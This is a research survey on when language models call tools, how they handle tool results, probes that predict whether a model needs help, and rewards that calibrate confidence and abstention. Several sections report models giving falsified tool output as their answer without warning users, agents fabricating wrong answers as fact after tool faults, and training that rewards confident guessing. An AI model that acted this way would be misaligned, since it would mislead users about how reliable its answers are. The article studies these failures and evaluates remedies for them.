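*Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) separates the effect of running a tool from the effect of writing requests in the tool's format. Running the tool helped, but on word problems with distracting details, the format hurt results more than the tool improved them, and plain written reasoning worked best.

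Whether tools help also depends on the software around the model. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tool descriptions from two agent programs, each running two models on two sets of questions. Average accuracy fell in three of four cases with ZeroClaw and rose in three of four with OpenCode. Tools made the model Kimi less consistent in OpenCode, where it got 104 of 120 attempts at AIME problems right with them and 116 without. But it solved all 30 problems at least once with tools and only 29 without.

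All these comparisons change the prompt along with the tool. To isolate the value of a call, *CoBRA* (2026) keeps the prompt and the list of tools the same, but blocks the call at the first decision in some runs and forces it in others. If Zeng and colleagues had done this, the difference between their runs would have measured the effect of the calls alone.

Tools can still improve a model's accuracy overall. In *ReVision* (2026), they raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on all six sets of questions about images. Some answers that were right without tools were wrong with them, though a few such reversals would occur between any two runs of a model whose answers vary. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) found large gains from tools on short factual questions but weak gains on mathematics. On some of the mathematics, running code replaced long written reasoning and reduced the number of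 tokens, so a call that doesn't improve accuracy can still save computation.

### Training away the extra calls

Zeng and colleagues also followed three Qwen2.5 models through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per AIME problem. All three models ended up making more calls than the researchers estimated a problem could reasonably need. A later section explains why such rewards produce extra calls.

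Some of the extra calls were probably useful, since the same training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10% to 40% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 3% to 23% on the 2025 ones. That leaves the question of how many calls training can remove without losing those gains, and the paper tries two ways of removing them.

The first remedy trains a model on pairs of answers to the same problem so that it prefers a correct answer with no tool calls or one call over an answer with many. After this training, ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 87% to 94%. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose three points on GSM8K and about seven on the 2025 AIME problems but fell ten on the 2024 ones. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the ten-point drop is three problems.

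The second remedy changes the reward. A correct answer still earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, but each call takes 0.05 off the reward for a correct answer. If a model is right with probability p by itself and q after one call, answering alone is worth 2p − 1 on average and calling is worth 1.95q − 1. It should therefore answer alone when

p ≥ 0.975q.

With a perfect tool, this sets the threshold at 97.5%, so the model still earns more reward on average by calling the tool whenever its own answer has more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong.

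Compared with rewarding only correct answers, the new reward cut tool calls from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose slightly for the larger, so roughly two-thirds of the calls added almost nothing to accuracy, at least on these tests. The training used only mathematics and a code interpreter, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to search engines.

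### When the tool and the model disagree

A tool call only helps if the model uses the result well. Suppose the model is right with probability p, the tool is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. The chance that only the tool is right is q(1 − p), and the chance that only the model is right is p(1 − q). The first is larger exactly when q is larger than p, so when the two answers differ, the model should go with whichever is more reliable on that question. If a calculator is right 99.9% of the time and the model 90%, the calculator is about 111 times as likely as the model to be right when they disagree.

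Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found that models sometimes stuck with their own reasoning when their code had returned the correct answer. One problem asked for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model's reasoning gave 18 and its code correctly returned 17, but it answered 18. They call this error "Tool Ignored". Across four open models trained to combine reasoning with code, it accounted for at least 15% of errors on every set of mathematics problems. For a model that gets 44% of problems wrong, as SimpleTIR-7B did on average, 15% of errors is about 7% of all answers.

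Xu and colleagues also report that 40% to 60% of wrong answers contained a conflict between the reasoning and the code's output, and that the model followed its own reasoning in over half of these conflicts. Wrong answers are a biased sample because they exclude cases where the model dropped a mistaken idea, accepted the correct output and got the answer right. The SimpleTIR prompt also explicitly allowed the model to disbelieve the code's result. Another language model did the classifying, so the percentages are approximate.

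Their remedy takes the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities for the code it has just written. If the mean is at least 0.96, software inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points. Setting the threshold so low that the model always accepted the result lowered accuracy, because code can run correctly and still be the wrong program for the problem.

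The opposite failure looks more common in newer, general-purpose models. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) secretly altered what tools returned to 14 models. They replaced facts in search results with plausible false ones, changed or added a claim in document summaries written by a second model, and multiplied or divided code output by a random factor, sometimes reversing its sign. The right-hand column covers questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

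| Tool | Final answer used the false result | Same, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The search figures are less damning than they look. Many of the questions concern facts that change, so a model has good reason to use a fresh search result instead of its memory, and it had no way to detect that the researchers had altered the results. But all 14 models answered correctly from memory that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that can't change, and several switched to Albert II after an altered search. Even when the false result was absurd, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, models used it 12.6% of the time.

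With code, a model can often detect a false result without redoing the calculation. An error of 5% would turn 347 × 28 from 9,716 into 10,201.8, which can't be the product of two whole numbers. Yet the GPT models, which solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without the tool, gave the tool's false output as their answer on about half or more of the problems they could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 7.1% and Meta's Muse Glimmer on 4.7%, so using tools doesn't make this error unavoidable.

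A smaller search test covered four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. They used the false result about half the time overall, and on 33.3% to 40.0% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. That is lower than the 14-model average, but still high.

Whether more capable models are better at resisting wrong tool output seems to depend on the tool. Yang, Song and colleagues found that larger models generally accepted fewer false results, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that stronger models copied the output of a graph neural network, a program that classifies items by their links to one another, more completely than weaker models did, even when they could have done better on their own.

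Most real tool failures are less deceptive. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into working files, databases and web requests in 2,100 runs with four agents. The agents recovered and reached the right result in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the agent. They presented a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26% of runs, typically after accepting the faulty data without trying again.

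Sometimes a tool's output is correct, but the model doesn't use the relevant part. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. When the agents had to look up sections of the report instead of being shown all of it, they computed the correct value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. An instruction naming the report as the authority largely fixed this, and GPT-5.2 returned to its earlier accuracy.

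General warnings help less. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistent misleading results could leave agents worse off than having no results, and that telling them to be sceptical helped only modestly. In the experiments by Yang, Song and colleagues, an instruction to check conflicting results with further tool calls cut the use of false code output from 40.2% to 30.4%, and of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, without reducing accuracy when the tools worked. Kaynar and colleagues got a larger relative improvement from separate software that checked the agents' claims against the tool output and told them what to correct, which cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%.

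Models often give a false tool result as their answer even when their written reasoning points out a problem with it. When two Qwen models answered with a false code output, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and included the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that used a false search or code result warned the user. Six models used false outputs 40.2% of the time when they came from a code tool, but 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same outputs.

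## Do models fail to see that they need help, or fail to act on it?

A model that skips a calculator it needed may have failed at monitoring, by overestimating its own arithmetic, or at control, by not acting on a sign of trouble in its activations. If the sign is there, outside software could detect it and decide whether to use the calculator. If there is no sign, the model needs a better estimate of its own ability before other remedies will help.

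### Building a probe for need

To look for such a sign, researchers take the tools away and have the model answer a set of questions. They label a question 1 if the model got it wrong, and so needed the tool, and 0 if it got it right. (The last section covered how strict that test should be.) They then run the model on each question again, stop it before it writes anything, and store the activations at the last token of the prompt. Finally, they fit a linear classifier to these activations, like the confidence probe described earlier, but with its output p now being the chance that the model needs help.

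If a model gets most two-digit products right and most six-digit products wrong, the probe's weights will reflect whatever differs between the model's activations in the two cases. That difference could be something like an estimate of whether the model can solve the problem, or just the length of the numbers.

In an earlier paper, *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had another language model write questions, each with a short verdict on whether it needed a tool, rather than using the model's own failures. They ran these through the model under two contrasting instructions and took the main direction in which its activations differed. Their system MeCo asks the model whether it needs a tool, scores the activation at its "yes" or "no" along that direction, and can overrule the answer if the score is on the wrong side of a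 threshold.

With a short prompt, MeCo raised Llama-3-8B's share of correct decisions on a benchmark of 1,040 queries from 58.3% to 74.0%. It helped much less, from 61.9% to 65.0%, when the prompt also gave reasons for using tools and five examples. For Llama-3-70B, the fuller prompt without MeCo raised the share from 68.8% to 84.6%, while MeCo with the short prompt raised it to 79.6%. The benchmark's labels are the same for every model, so a good score shows that a model recognises requests no model could answer alone, such as one for today's weather, but is weak evidence of whether it knows the limits of its own arithmetic.

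### When2Tool

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) based their labels on each model's own failures. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments, each with working tools. These test three questions that a model faces, with six environments for each question.

| Question | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Can I compute this? | 20 + 20 | An 11-digit number times a 12-digit one |
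| Do I know this? | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of a treaty that the researchers invented |
| Can I carry out these steps? | The output of print(2+3) | The output of a program with 20 rounds of calculation |

Without tools, the six models tested solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. When given tools, they called them freely. On 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

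Sun and colleagues first tried to reduce tool calls with prompts. When they told Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly, its calls on 2,250 single-step tasks fell from 2,118 to 484, and its accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points. For every 100 calls it cut, it got about 17 fewer right answers on easy tasks and 42 fewer on hard ones, so it needed some of the calls it cut. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B lost nearly as much accuracy. The prompt worked better on the two Llama models, which made over a fifth fewer calls and got slightly more tasks right.

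The probe predicted which tasks a model would fail without tools with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues used this signal in Probe-and-Prefill, which writes the first sentence of the model's response. If p is below a threshold, the sentence is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it is a statement that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the response and can still do something else. The calculation adds less than a millisecond. These are the results with the threshold at 0.5.

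| Model | Probe's AUROC | Accuracy by default | Accuracy with Probe-and-Prefill | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 88.2% | 88.3% | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 89.2% | 88.5% | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 93.7% | 92.4% | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 94.1% | 90.1% | −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 79.5% | 69.7% | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 83.1% | 88.3% | −34% |

On average, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. That average includes a gain of 5.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B, while the other five models lost an average of 3.1 points. Llama's gain probably has little to do with the probe, because the model scored between 88% and 89% and made 2,800 to 3,000 calls at every threshold, so the sentence had little effect on it.

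Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many points each call deducts. Suppose a wrong answer loses four points, as in the earlier examples. Losing 1.7 percentage points of accuracy then lowers the score by 8.5 points per 100 questions, while avoiding about 48 calls. The trade raises the score only if each call deducts more than about 0.18 points, and a calculator call in those examples deducted 0.01. A less aggressive threshold of 0.3 avoids the loss of accuracy for some models. With it, Qwen3-4B made 19% fewer calls and had slightly higher accuracy than its default (90.4%).

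The probe also did better than the model's own statements. Sun and colleagues kept the prefilled sentences but tried other ways of choosing between them. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B got 90.4% right when the probe chose. It got 87.1% when the choice depended on the model's answer to whether it could manage alone, and 85.6% when it depended on how likely the model was to begin a tool call.

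On tasks with three dependent steps, the two Llama models had the opposite problem and made too few calls, which a prompt that discourages calls can't correct. Probe-and-Prefill raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 40.2% to 60.2% with 35% more calls, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 62.4% to 80.3% with 82% more.

### When the call itself is malformed

Sun and colleagues also had the models first reason about whether they needed a tool. This cut Qwen3-14B's tool calls from 2,211 to 1,589 and its accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy fell much further on the Llama models, from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B.

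Both models wrote that they were going to call a tool, so they hadn't decided to do without one, but they almost never produced a valid request. Llama-3.1-8B made two valid calls in 2,250 tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made none. Their scores were even lower than the 42.7% and 53.0% they got across the whole benchmark when answering directly without tools, presumably because a model that announces a call and then stops has given no answer.

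Sun and colleagues treat this collapse as their most striking evidence that a model can know it needs a tool and fail to act, since the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.9. But a model that writes "I need the calculator" has recognised the need and decided to act on it. It failed to format the request correctly, which is a more ordinary fault and probably easier to fix. This fault also can't explain the models' default behaviour, because Llama-3.1-8B made 3,708 calls under the default prompt. The Qwen models are better evidence for a gap between knowing and acting, since they kept making valid calls under every prompt.

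### Where the wrong choices come from

Cheng and colleagues looked for where the choice goes wrong, using their strict ten-attempt test of need from the last section. They gave four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions. In addition to the arithmetic mismatches already described, the models' tool use did not match their need on 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

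| Model | Arithmetic: called when needed | Arithmetic: called when not needed | TruthfulQA: called when needed | TruthfulQA: called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B used the calculator too often, and the other three models mostly used it too little. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B instead skipped searches it needed, while Qwen3-4B's needless searches outnumbered the necessary ones it skipped. So no model can be fixed just by making it more or less willing to call tools. Llama-3.2-3B's calculator use is the oddest case, because it called the calculator slightly more often on problems it could solve without help than on problems it couldn't.

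Cheng and colleagues then trained two probes on each model's activations, one for whether the model needed the tool and one for whether it was about to call it. Both probes worked on arithmetic. They compared the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, the vectors for need and action partly aligned. In the late layers at the last token, where the model's next token is determined, they were close to right angles. In a follow-up on Llama-3.1-70B, the late-layer similarity at the last token was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for TruthfulQA.

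The right angle between the two classifiers may explain less than it seems to. Across the four models, the published counts give a correlation of only −0.07 to 0.22 between needing the calculator and calling it. Two classifiers trained on such weakly related labels would probably point in different directions regardless of how the model worked internally, so the angle largely reflects the same mismatch already seen in the models' behaviour.

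Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing, for each question, whether the model needed help, what the probe predicted and what the model did. In most mismatches between need and action, the probe was right and the model acted against its prediction. They also made the models follow the probe on held-out questions, which reduced mismatches on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining mismatches are the probe's own errors, so at least 77% of Qwen3-8B's original mismatches and 61% of Llama-3.1-8B's must have occurred even though the probe was right. On TruthfulQA, the same calculation gives minimums of only 35% and 45%.

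Some of that improvement could come from a fixed rule that ignores the individual problem. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on only 14.5% of the arithmetic problems, so never calling it would have cut mismatches to 14.5%. The probe's rate was only about five points lower. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, never calling a tool would have produced fewer mismatches than the model's own choices. The measure also counts a needless call as heavily as a missed one, although a needless calculator call does little harm. The probe's result for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic is more convincing, because it left 14.8% of problems mismatched, while never calling would have left 40.6% and always calling 59.4%.

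### What sets off a call

If need has so little influence on the action, other factors must have more. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found two strong ones in Qwen3-8B: the wording of the request and the part of the prompt that shows the model how to format a call. The model's probability of starting with a tool call averaged 0.85 for neutrally worded coding requests and 0.004 for requests with verbs such as "discuss". The model almost stopped calling tools when the researchers removed the format instructions, and it called them nearly every time when only those instructions remained.

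They then took the average difference in activations between requests with verbs like "write" and requests with verbs like "discuss". Adding this difference at one layer made the model call a tool, and subtracting it stopped the call. The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations, where adding the difference turned 70% of text replies into calls and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. They had chosen pairs of prompts in which changing the verb flipped the decision, so the experiment doesn't show how often one word matters in ordinary use. But it does suggest why Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 45% of the sums it could always do. The prompt had set a default of calling, and nothing in the wording of a sum counters it.

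Cheng and colleagues likewise found that pushing activations along their action direction corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong choices they tried it on. They had no equivalent test for the need direction, so they acknowledge that their evidence for it is only correlational. Nobody has shown that the models use the information the need probe detects.

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, tested whether information present in a model also controls its behaviour. They could predict a missed tool call from one or two neurons, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 across six models. But random sets of neurons predicted errors about as well as their selected set of the same size, and changing the neurons the detector relied on had no more effect than changing others. To alter the model's behaviour, they had to build separate directions from a much larger set of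 neurons.

Ke and colleagues then applied those directions only when the detector predicted an error. Wrong calls, meaning calls made when no suitable tool was available, fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and accuracy on requests that required a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. A model can recognise that no suitable tool is available without knowing anything about its own ability.

### Does the model know, or does the question show it?

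Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need tools. Their probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict need, but for many of their tasks, recognising the kind of question could also predict it. Easy sums in When2Tool use numbers up to 40, and hard ones use numbers with ten or more digits. Hard factual questions ask about things like "Taskforce Nimbus-73".

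Difficulty level alone could explain some of the probe's performance. Based on the success rates Sun and colleagues report for Qwen3-14B, knowing only whether a task was easy, medium or hard would give an AUROC of about 0.78, compared with the probe's 0.96. The probe also did well within each level (0.91 to 0.96), but every level mixes 15 kinds of single-step task. For example, an easy question may ask for the capital of France or for the MD5 hash of "hello", and a classifier could tell these apart by learning that models are bad at computing hashes.

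Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At similar numbers of calls, Qwen3-4B got 82.2% right with this difficulty probe and 84.8% with the need probe. The difficulty probe also had a third less training data, so the need probe's true advantage may be smaller than 2.6 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out surface cues.

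The fairest way to test a classifier trained on a model's activations is to compare it with one trained only on the words of the question. Kazei (2026) made this comparison in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, predicting whether a model would answer factual questions correctly. On a purpose-built set of 784 questions, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B improved accuracy by at most about three points over the best classifier that didn't use them. On two sets of trivia questions, the activations of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points, and about 81% of this advantage carried over from one set of questions to another. Models therefore seem to differ in whether they have information about themselves that can't be inferred from the question.

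That makes Llama-3.2-3B the best candidate for a model that detects when it needs help but doesn't act on it. Its activations contain a good deal of information about whether it will get a factual question right, but in Cheng and colleagues' test it skipped the search on 74% of the TruthfulQA questions where it needed one. The two experiments used different questions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

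In other comparisons, activations have a smaller advantage over text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations added about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline built on features of the question. Most of that advantage disappeared when activations were compared with a word-frequency classifier given the same opening tokens of the model's response. In programming, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) finds that prompt length alone predicts success better than chance, and describes a way to remove information about length from the activations before training a probe.

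*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations show if a request calls for outside information, some processing, or a change to something in the world. Classifiers given only the text got all three right for 83% to 86% of requests, and probes on four models did so for 92.5% to 94.8%. The paper then tested requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a report called "Current Stock" but already contains the number it asks for. Accuracy fell to between 36% and 39% for the text classifiers and between 58% and 62% for the probes. This suggests that the probes picked up more than vocabulary but still depended heavily on it.

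Models do much worse when they have to put the same judgement into words. In Choo and colleagues' test, they got 54% to 69% of the requests fully right. When Cheng and colleagues asked models whether they needed a tool, the answers had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.23 with real need on arithmetic, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every question in TruthfulQA. Both comparisons favour the probe, which learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while Choo and colleagues' prompt gave the models four. Some of the knowledge the probe seems to find in the models may therefore come from the labels.

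### Why factual questions are harder

Cheng and colleagues' need probe was weaker on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic. They scored the probe with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction and isn't inflated when one label is much more common. In Llama-3.1-70B, the coefficient reached 0.4 at 86% of the probed positions for arithmetic and at 40% for TruthfulQA.

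They attribute this to a contrast that earlier sections also found with confidence, that hard sums look hard but hard factual questions often don't. This counts against reading the arithmetic result as self-knowledge, since the probe works best where someone who knew nothing about the model could have made the same prediction.

Two things about TruthfulQA probably also contribute. It tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, which are the kind of confident mistake that is hardest to detect. It is also small: with 30% held back for testing, about 570 questions were left to train the probe, compared with 2,800 for arithmetic.

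In arithmetic, it is fair to say that models fail to act on their need for help, even if all they have to go on is the question. If the length of the numbers is enough to predict that a model will get a product wrong, that information is available to the model too, yet it still often answers without the calculator. On factual questions, failing to see the need is more of the problem, since even a probe trained to detect that need often misses it.

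### Does the signal carry over?

A probe that had only learned to recognise particular kinds of task should do badly on new ones. Sun and colleagues trained probes on three of the five single-step environments for each question, then tested them on all five. The results were close to those of probes trained on all five. This is encouraging, but the test was lenient because three-fifths of it came from environments the probes had been trained on.

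The probe trained on When2Tool with Qwen3-4B was also tested, without changes, on six public sets of factual questions that require a search. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.80, down from 0.95 on its own benchmark. Some of what it learned carries over, but an operator who applied it to a new subject would lose much of its accuracy.

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each combine two facts. With probes retrained on each question set, Probe-and-Prefill cut the searches on HotpotQA from 802 to 404, and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%, a gain of seven questions out of 250. But a prompt stating that tool use was mandatory cut the searches to 367 and left accuracy at 26.0%. Most of Probe-and-Prefill's reduction in searches evidently came from making the model search less repetitively, which doesn't require knowing when to search.

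All these experiments use open models, because reading activations requires access to a model's internals. The models have between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, mostly under 15 billion. Several of the experiments also switched off the models' reasoning mode, which matters because Ke and colleagues found that turning it on in Qwen3 reduced needless tool calls but increased missed ones. A leading commercial model that reasons at length before it acts might match its tool calls to its needs much better, or its reasoning might lead it to skip the calculator more often when it needs it. Only the model's developer can examine its activations to find out.

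## Can training make a model's confidence and its "I don't know" match its accuracy?

Besides reading a model's activations, a developer can choose what training rewards. In the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts each question several times. A program gives an attempt 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, including when the answer is "I don't know." Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

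Under that scoring, a guess that is right with probability p scores p on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing never has a lower expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who bluff in exams that give no marks for a blank. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date, right about once in 365 tries, is nearly useless to a user but still scores more on average than "I don't know".

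Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give it less credit than a decent answer that contains mistakes. Training a model to abstain can therefore lower its headline scores. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

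| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right. Its abstentions had therefore mostly been good decisions, even though they would have lowered its position in a ranking by accuracy.

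Rewards for guessing don't explain every invented fact. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model trained only to predict text, before it learns to be an assistant, will make some errors even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing about a person reveals the date. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that such errors aren't inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

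### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in each benchmark question, to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). This is the earlier rule for abstaining, with the penalty L chosen so that the threshold L/(1 + L) equals t. With t = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8/0.2 = 4, as in the earlier examples. If a model is 30% sure of each of 100 answers, guessing on all of them earns 30 points under ordinary grading but loses 250 under this rule.

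The proposal is new in stating the penalty in the prompt and in bringing this practice to established benchmarks. Without a stated penalty, a cautious model and a bold one can each suit some purpose, so no single score can rank them fairly.

The 2026 paper tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When a mistake lost 1 point, stating the rule raised the average score of all four, with gains ranging from 0.03 points per question for Gemini to 0.20 for Grok. A simple check outside the model, asking each question twice and withholding the answer if the two responses disagreed, did about as well or better. For GPT-5, the rule raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18, the check alone raised it to 0.28, and both together raised it to 0.30. But the check made every model look 3 to 13 percentage points worse on ordinary accuracy.

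The results for larger penalties are less encouraging. When a mistake lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to everything. This happened even though the prompt stated the rule.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found much the same with GPT-5 mini. Their prompts offered 1 point for a right answer and 0.4 for abstaining. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100 should have raised the confidence the model needed to answer from 70% to over 99%. Instead, about 42% of its answers were wrong in both cases. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut the share of wrong answers to 28.5%, but the model should then never have answered, since a right answer earned only 1 point. The model seems to treat the numbers as a hint about how careful to be.

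Users rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer's general guidance has to fill the gap. According to their summary of the December 2025 version, the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking requires some penalty for mistakes but doesn't set its size. A penalty of 0.01, which gives a confidence threshold of about 1%, satisfies it, and so does a penalty of 99, which gives a threshold of 99%. A model could therefore follow the guidance while guessing at nearly everything or answering almost nothing.

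### Why squared error rewards an honest percentage

If a model reported p accurately, the user or the surrounding software could apply whatever threshold the situation needed. Training can reward accurate reports with a scoring rule that meteorologists have used since 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is therefore (1 − q)² when the model is right and q² when it is wrong, and its average is

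p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term, (q − p)², is zero when the reported confidence q equals the true probability p and positive otherwise. The last term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on q, so the model minimizes its average penalty by reporting the true probability. A model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% and about 0.27 if it reports 95%.

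The penalty has to square the difference. With the plain difference, the average penalty would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For the same model, that is 0.42 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%, so training would push every probability above one half towards 100%.

But the Brier score has a serious weakness when it is the only reward. An honest model's penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 1 or 0. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and reporting 0% confidence in it.

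Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by subtracting the Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The average reward becomes

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

If a model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being correct, p, its expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model still does better by choosing answers that are more likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

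### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning and answer first, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then its confidence as a percentage. The researchers tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

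| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 53% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46% | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model that judges the answers | 63.0% | 7% | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24% | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21% | 0.68 |

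On familiar questions, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error and lost less than a point of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error was still only 9%, while adding the analysis to the model rewarded just for right answers reduced its error from 37% to 34%.

The 3% calibration error is less impressive than it looks, though. The model rewarded only for right answers had 63% accuracy, a calibration error of 37% and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures it would get by reporting 100% confidence every time. RLCR reduced the average Brier penalty from 0.37 to 0.21. A model with RLCR's accuracy that reported 62% confidence on every question would have a penalty of about 0.235, so a model could get more than 80% of the improvement by learning only its overall success rate. The rest comes from telling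 its better answers from its worse ones, which the RLCR model does only moderately well (AUROC 0.69).

The 21% error on unfamiliar questions is half the untrained model's, but it is still large for deciding when to hand a question over. Suppose the model reports 90% confidence but is right 69% of the time, and it could ask the person from the earlier examples. Because 90% is above the 85% threshold, it answers, and loses 0.8 points per question compared with asking. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar tasks is often high, and that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

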